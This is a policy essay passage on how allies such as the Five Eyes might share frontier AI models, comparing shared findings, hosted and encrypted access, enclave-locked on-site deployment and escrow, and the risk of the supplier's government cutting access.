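Defenders of the Five Eyes comparison have another reply to the sceptics. An owner cannot take back a copy of the weights, and anyone who steals the copy gets the whole model, but both problems arise only if the owner transfers the weights. An ally that wants to find flaws in its power stations' software needs a model's answers, which the owner can supply while keeping the weights, or at least keeping them locked.

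This is a good reply for the supplier, but the recipient has more reason to hesitate, because these arrangements are safe for the supplier mostly when it can end them.

### Passing on what a model finds

A list of software flaws found by the owner's model works like any other intelligence product. The partner can keep and copy the list, but the owner can stop sending new ones. A leaked list helps attackers until someone repairs the flaws, after which it is nearly worthless.

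Allies can share test results in the same way. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), dated 13 October, promises that the two countries will exchange more information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased American models. If the developer lets Britain pass on the results, Canada could learn what such a model can do without using it.

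Findings are less useful for a country's own secret systems. Stanciuc reports that Claude Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government test. To get the same service through findings alone, Australia would have to send its classified software to the United States, and the Americans would know the software's weaknesses before Australia had fixed them. Widely used software, such as Windows, doesn't raise this problem.

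A list of flaws also leaves the recipient with most of the work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes the programme that gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, reports that the slow part is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Many participants were already using the model to write the repairs, which a partner with only a list could not do.

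### Using a model on the owner's machines

Hosted access resembles a flow of intelligence reports on questions the partner chooses. If access ends, the partner keeps only the answers it has already received.

Some copying is still possible through distillation. *The classified frontier* reports that Anthropic caught three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generating more than 16 million conversations with Claude to train their own systems. An allied ministry would be easier to catch than a company using fake accounts, because the model's owner would know whose account it was.

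The partner's first worry is that the provider may see its secrets. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an online essay, describes running the model inside sealed hardware and keeping the user's questions encrypted until they reach that hardware, so the provider cannot read them or give them to a court. The essay explains that the same hardware can also protect the weights.

Some information still escapes. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the Canadian company's encrypted service, acknowledges that an observer could see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they go to. If GCHQ's traffic tripled overnight, the provider could guess that something had happened but not what it was.

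Encryption also reduces the owner's oversight. A provider that cannot read a ministry's questions cannot easily tell whether the ministry is defending its own network or attacking someone else's. The provider could put automatic filters inside the sealed hardware, but the ministry would want proof that the filters did not send information back to the provider.

Encryption does not prevent users from being cut off, because whoever operates the machines can still stop the service, as Cohere notes. After the US directive of June 2026, Australian researchers, clinicians and analysts lost access to two Anthropic models within hours, with "no warning and no backup plan", according to *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot).

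### How a locked model works

Locked on-site deployment relies on hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that other software on the same machine cannot look into. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that AMD and Intel build them into server processors and that Nvidia's H100 accelerator has them too. The process works roughly as follows:

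1. The owner encrypts the weights and signs the file. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls the encrypted model "inert", because anyone who copies it at this stage cannot run it.
2. The owner sends the file to the partner's data centre, over a network or by courier. The processors there contain secret keys that the manufacturer built into them.
3. When a machine starts, its enclave produces a signed statement of what hardware it is and what software it is running. This step is called attestation.
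4. A key server compares the statement with a list of approved configurations and releases the decryption key only if they match. If the partner has changed the software so that it saves the weights to a disk, the statement changes too, and the server refuses.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers questions. The processor encrypts data before sending it out to memory, and the approved software lets answers out but not weights.

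Attestation can also protect the partner. Before sending any questions, its officials can check that the enclave is genuine and running the code they expect.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for confidential inference. The security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says the approach is meant to protect both the weights and the users' data. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed confidential inference as something to implement. It warned that a system ready for real use has to protect not only the enclave but also the prompts, the answers and the weights in the accelerators' memory.

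Many government users would also want a network with no outside connection. This keeps out thieves working over the internet, but it changes who controls the keys, because the key server has to be at the partner's site or a courier has to bring the keys. The owner also cannot monitor how the partner uses the model or switch it off remotely.

The owner could issue keys that expire, so that the model stops unless the owner renews them. The enclave would then need a clock that the partner could not turn back.

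### What the lock cannot guarantee

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, such a system is meant to stop the people who run the machines from seeing the weights or the keys through normal administrative tools. It does not protect against physical attacks, a corrupt administrator of the key server, or side channels, which are clues such as how long a calculation takes. It also does not protect the user from malicious software provided by the model's supplier.

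Physical attacks are a practical possibility. In October 2025 researchers, including a team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that a device placed between a server's processor and its memory could defeat the encryption while the machine was running. Intel (2025) explains that the device records encrypted data that can take only a few values, and the attacker uses these records to build a dictionary for decoding the data. Intel said such attacks remained outside what its product was designed to stop. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix.

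The accelerators' own memory is another weak point. *CloakLM* (2026), a research paper on protecting weights, points out that common programs for running models keep the weights in large unbroken blocks and read them repeatedly in a predictable order, which helps an attacker who can see the memory reconstruct the model. The paper proposes scattering and shuffling the weights to supplement enclaves.

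A state that holds the machines is well placed to carry out such an attack, because it can take a server to a laboratory, try for months, and order its own staff to help. None of the technical measures described here is guaranteed to stop it, so the owner would have to rely on seals that show tampering, engineers at the site, and the ally's unwillingness to break its word.

The lock can still be useful among allies. Australia is unlikely to dismantle servers to steal an American model, but a disloyal administrator in Canberra might copy a file if it were easy. A lock might prevent leaks like Mistral's in 2024, when a customer's employee leaked one of its models.

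The lock also has to hold only while the model is worth stealing. If an attack takes a laboratory six months and free models catch up in four, the attacker gains little more than some knowledge of how the developer built the model. The danger is greater once someone has worked out the method, since attacking the next model might take only days.

### Models in government data centres

The best-known delivery of a closed model to an isolated government machine took place inside the United States, when OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and accelerator chips. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network and planned to use it to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. OpenAI's *US Department of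 Energy collaboration* describes the installation as a shared resource for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

The isolated network may not be why the weights were carried in briefcases. Venado moved to the secure network in August, three months after the weights arrived, according to a passage from Keating's (2026) *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The laboratory says only that the move took place earlier that year.

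OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories used its models. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. The laboratory's announcement does not mention encrypted weights or sealed hardware. The case shows that delivering a model this way is practical, but it is weak evidence that a developer would accept the same arrangement abroad, because OpenAI was dealing with its own government, under American law, at a site that already guarded nuclear secrets.

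Google has gone further with allies. In September, Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to build an isolated cloud for Britain's Ministry of Defence, with Google's AI tools available on it. The ministry's critical data would stay in Britain, and Google would hire a dedicated British team to manage the technology. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* reported a similar sale to NATO's communications agency a few months later.

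These isolated systems can run Google's Gemini models. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, says fully disconnected customers use hardware supplied by Google. The models he names are the latest versions of Gemini Flash, which Google designs for speed and low cost, so a customer may not get the most capable model. NVIDIA says its enclaves keep customers' prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted when Gemini runs on their premises.

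Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* shows how much control an owner can keep by contract, though a ministry may negotiate its own version. Google operates its generative models itself, even inside the customer's data centre. The customer may use the models only through Google's interface, and may not download any part of them or use their answers to build a similar model. It must keep the machines in secured rooms, escort visitors, track storage devices and report breaches promptly. If the customer breaks the security rules, Google can suspend its use of the models immediately. The customer must delete the models when the contract ends.

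Britain accepted similar duties towards American secrets in its 1961 exchange of letters with the United States. Here, though, the other party is a company, and its terms also protect the customer. If the ministry fine-tunes a Gemini model, Google owns the result but may not use it without the ministry's permission.

An order from Washington would probably take effect more slowly at such a site than it did on Anthropic's servers in June, because nobody could switch off a disconnected machine from California. But if Google's staff left, the ministry would have an ageing model and nobody authorised to maintain it.

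### The wait for Mythos Preview

Allied access to Claude Mythos Preview shows how hosted access works when the owner considers a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, published advice about such models on 9 and 30 April, but Australia did not yet have access to Mythos Preview.

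Allies were still waiting for the model, and so was CISA, the American agency that helps to protect banks and power plants. Axios reported on 21 April that CISA did not have it, although other US agencies were using it.

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, after each had met its security requirements. The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic's restricted AI model* cites a Financial Times report that the expansion covered the Five Eyes countries, NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency. The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and private companies, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

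Australia had waited 56 days. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, a comparable model, 143 days after the Mythos announcement, so the wait used up 39 per cent of the time in which defenders had the advantage. Australian organisations had at most 87 days left, and fewer if they needed time to set up the model.

Ten days after the expansion, the June directive barred foreigners from Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI* quoted experts who called the ban a wake-up call about relying on AI services owned overseas.

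An ally that had met every security requirement could still have to wait for the US government. Anthropic had worked with the government on the June expansion, but officials soon took a larger part in choosing the users. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, it said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible", according to Stan.

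### The price of a power to withdraw

The table compares the forms of sharing. Hosted access appears twice, because encryption changes what the owner can see.

| Form | What the partner keeps after a cut-off | What it could copy | How the owner can stop | What the owner can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Past findings | The findings | Send no more | Everything it sends |
| Hosted access | Past answers | Part of the ability, by distillation | Close the account, within minutes | Questions and answers |
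| Encrypted hosted access | Past answers | Part of the ability, by distillation | Close the account, within minutes | Timing and volume of use |
| Locked on-site deployment | The model, until its keys expire or the owner's staff remove it | Part of the ability by distillation, or all of it by breaking the lock | Withhold keys, staff and updates | Little, if the site is isolated |
| Weight transfer | The whole model | Everything | Refuse the next model | Nothing |

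Better encryption can ease both sides' worries about secrecy by hiding the user's questions and protecting the weights at the same time. But it cannot resolve their disagreement over withdrawing access, because the supplier has no control over the model during any extra time the recipient gains to use it.

Expiring keys give the partner the same time to keep using a locked model whatever the owner's reason for stopping. Suppose the keys last 90 days and the owner is equally likely to decide to stop on any of those days. The partner can then use the model for another 45 days on average. If the dispute is over tariffs, an ally has that time to move the defence of its power grid to another model. But if the owner has discovered that the partner is using the model to attack a neighbour, the partner can continue doing so for the same 45 days. Keys that last 14 days cut the average to seven days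 in both cases.

Dependence can also grow quickly. After o3 arrived at Los Alamos, Grider, who was at the lab, told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." An ally might begin with a trial and find within a year that its staff no longer knew how to work without the model.

### Proposals for guaranteed access

Several proposals try to make access more dependable without giving allies the weights. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, wants Australia to argue that trusted allies should have priority access to the most powerful models. It reports that Britain was already lobbying for a list of approved countries. It also suggests tiered access, in which only national security agencies and vetted organisations could use the strongest models, for defence. Independent experts, including the allies' AI safety institutes, would check claims that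 a model was too dangerous to share.

A list could have shortened Australia's wait for Mythos Preview, but a place on it would be a favour unless there were rules for how a country could lose it. The centre itself cites a prediction by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, that American licensing of models will be "informal, with no consistent rules". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes the uncertainty American companies have already faced over a programme that lets "trusted partners" use models before their public release.

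Chicago Policy Review addresses this weakness by proposing protection against abrupt withdrawal. It argues that allies should know what determines the level of capability they receive and when the United States may restrict it, and that Washington should treat a cut-off as an emergency measure, not a routine way to apply pressure. The emergency exception weakens this protection because the official who wants to cut off an ally also decides what counts as an emergency. The Commerce Department justified the June directive on security grounds, so a promise with such an exception might not have prevented it. If independent experts had to confirm the danger within a few days, the exception would be harder to abuse, though the ally would still be without the model in the meantime.

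Under the same article's proposal, allies would accept security duties in return, including reporting incidents and controlling who uses a model. Anthropic and Google already impose some of these duties on customers. The duties reduce the supplier's risk but do not bind the supplier, so an ally could spend heavily on security and still lose access over an unrelated dispute. The supplier may also be demanding better security than it has itself, since the leading developers cannot reliably keep out state hackers.

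None of these proposals includes escrow, which buyers of commercial software have long used. The supplier deposits its code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For a frontier model, the ally could hold an encrypted copy of the weights, and others would hold the key and release that key if the United States withdrew access in breach of an agreement.

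The hard part is deciding who controls the key. It could be split into five parts, one for each Five Eyes country. If any three parts can unlock the weights, three allies could release an American model against Washington's wishes, which no US government is likely to accept. If all five are needed, the United States can always refuse, so the deposit is worth nothing to the others. If four are needed, all four allies would have to agree to defy Washington.

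Escrow would also need a new deposit for every new model, and the US government could treat each deposit as an export and forbid it. Once the holders released the key, the ally would have the weights, with all the risks that carries, when its relations with the owner were worst.

The last remedy is for the middle powers to build a model themselves, as Abecassis and colleagues propose in their Oxford blueprint. American officials could not then switch it off, at least once the machines were running. The United States Studies Centre advises Australia against trying to build a frontier model, noting that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. Pooling money would partly answer this objection, since several countries together could afford a project too expensive for one.

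The partners in a joint project would still have to decide where to keep the weights. If the weights stayed in France, Canada would depend on France instead of the United States. If every member held a copy, a thief could target the least secure one. The partners would face the same choice between control and independence, although a country that had paid for part of the model would have a stronger claim to keep using it.

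Chicago Policy Review recommends that Europe negotiate enforceable rights to American models and build its own capacity wherever losing access would be intolerable. This is easier than matching the frontier in everything. To protect a power grid, for example, a country could run a weaker model that it controls alongside the American one and practise switching to it. Losing access to the American model would then weaken the grid's defences but not remove them.
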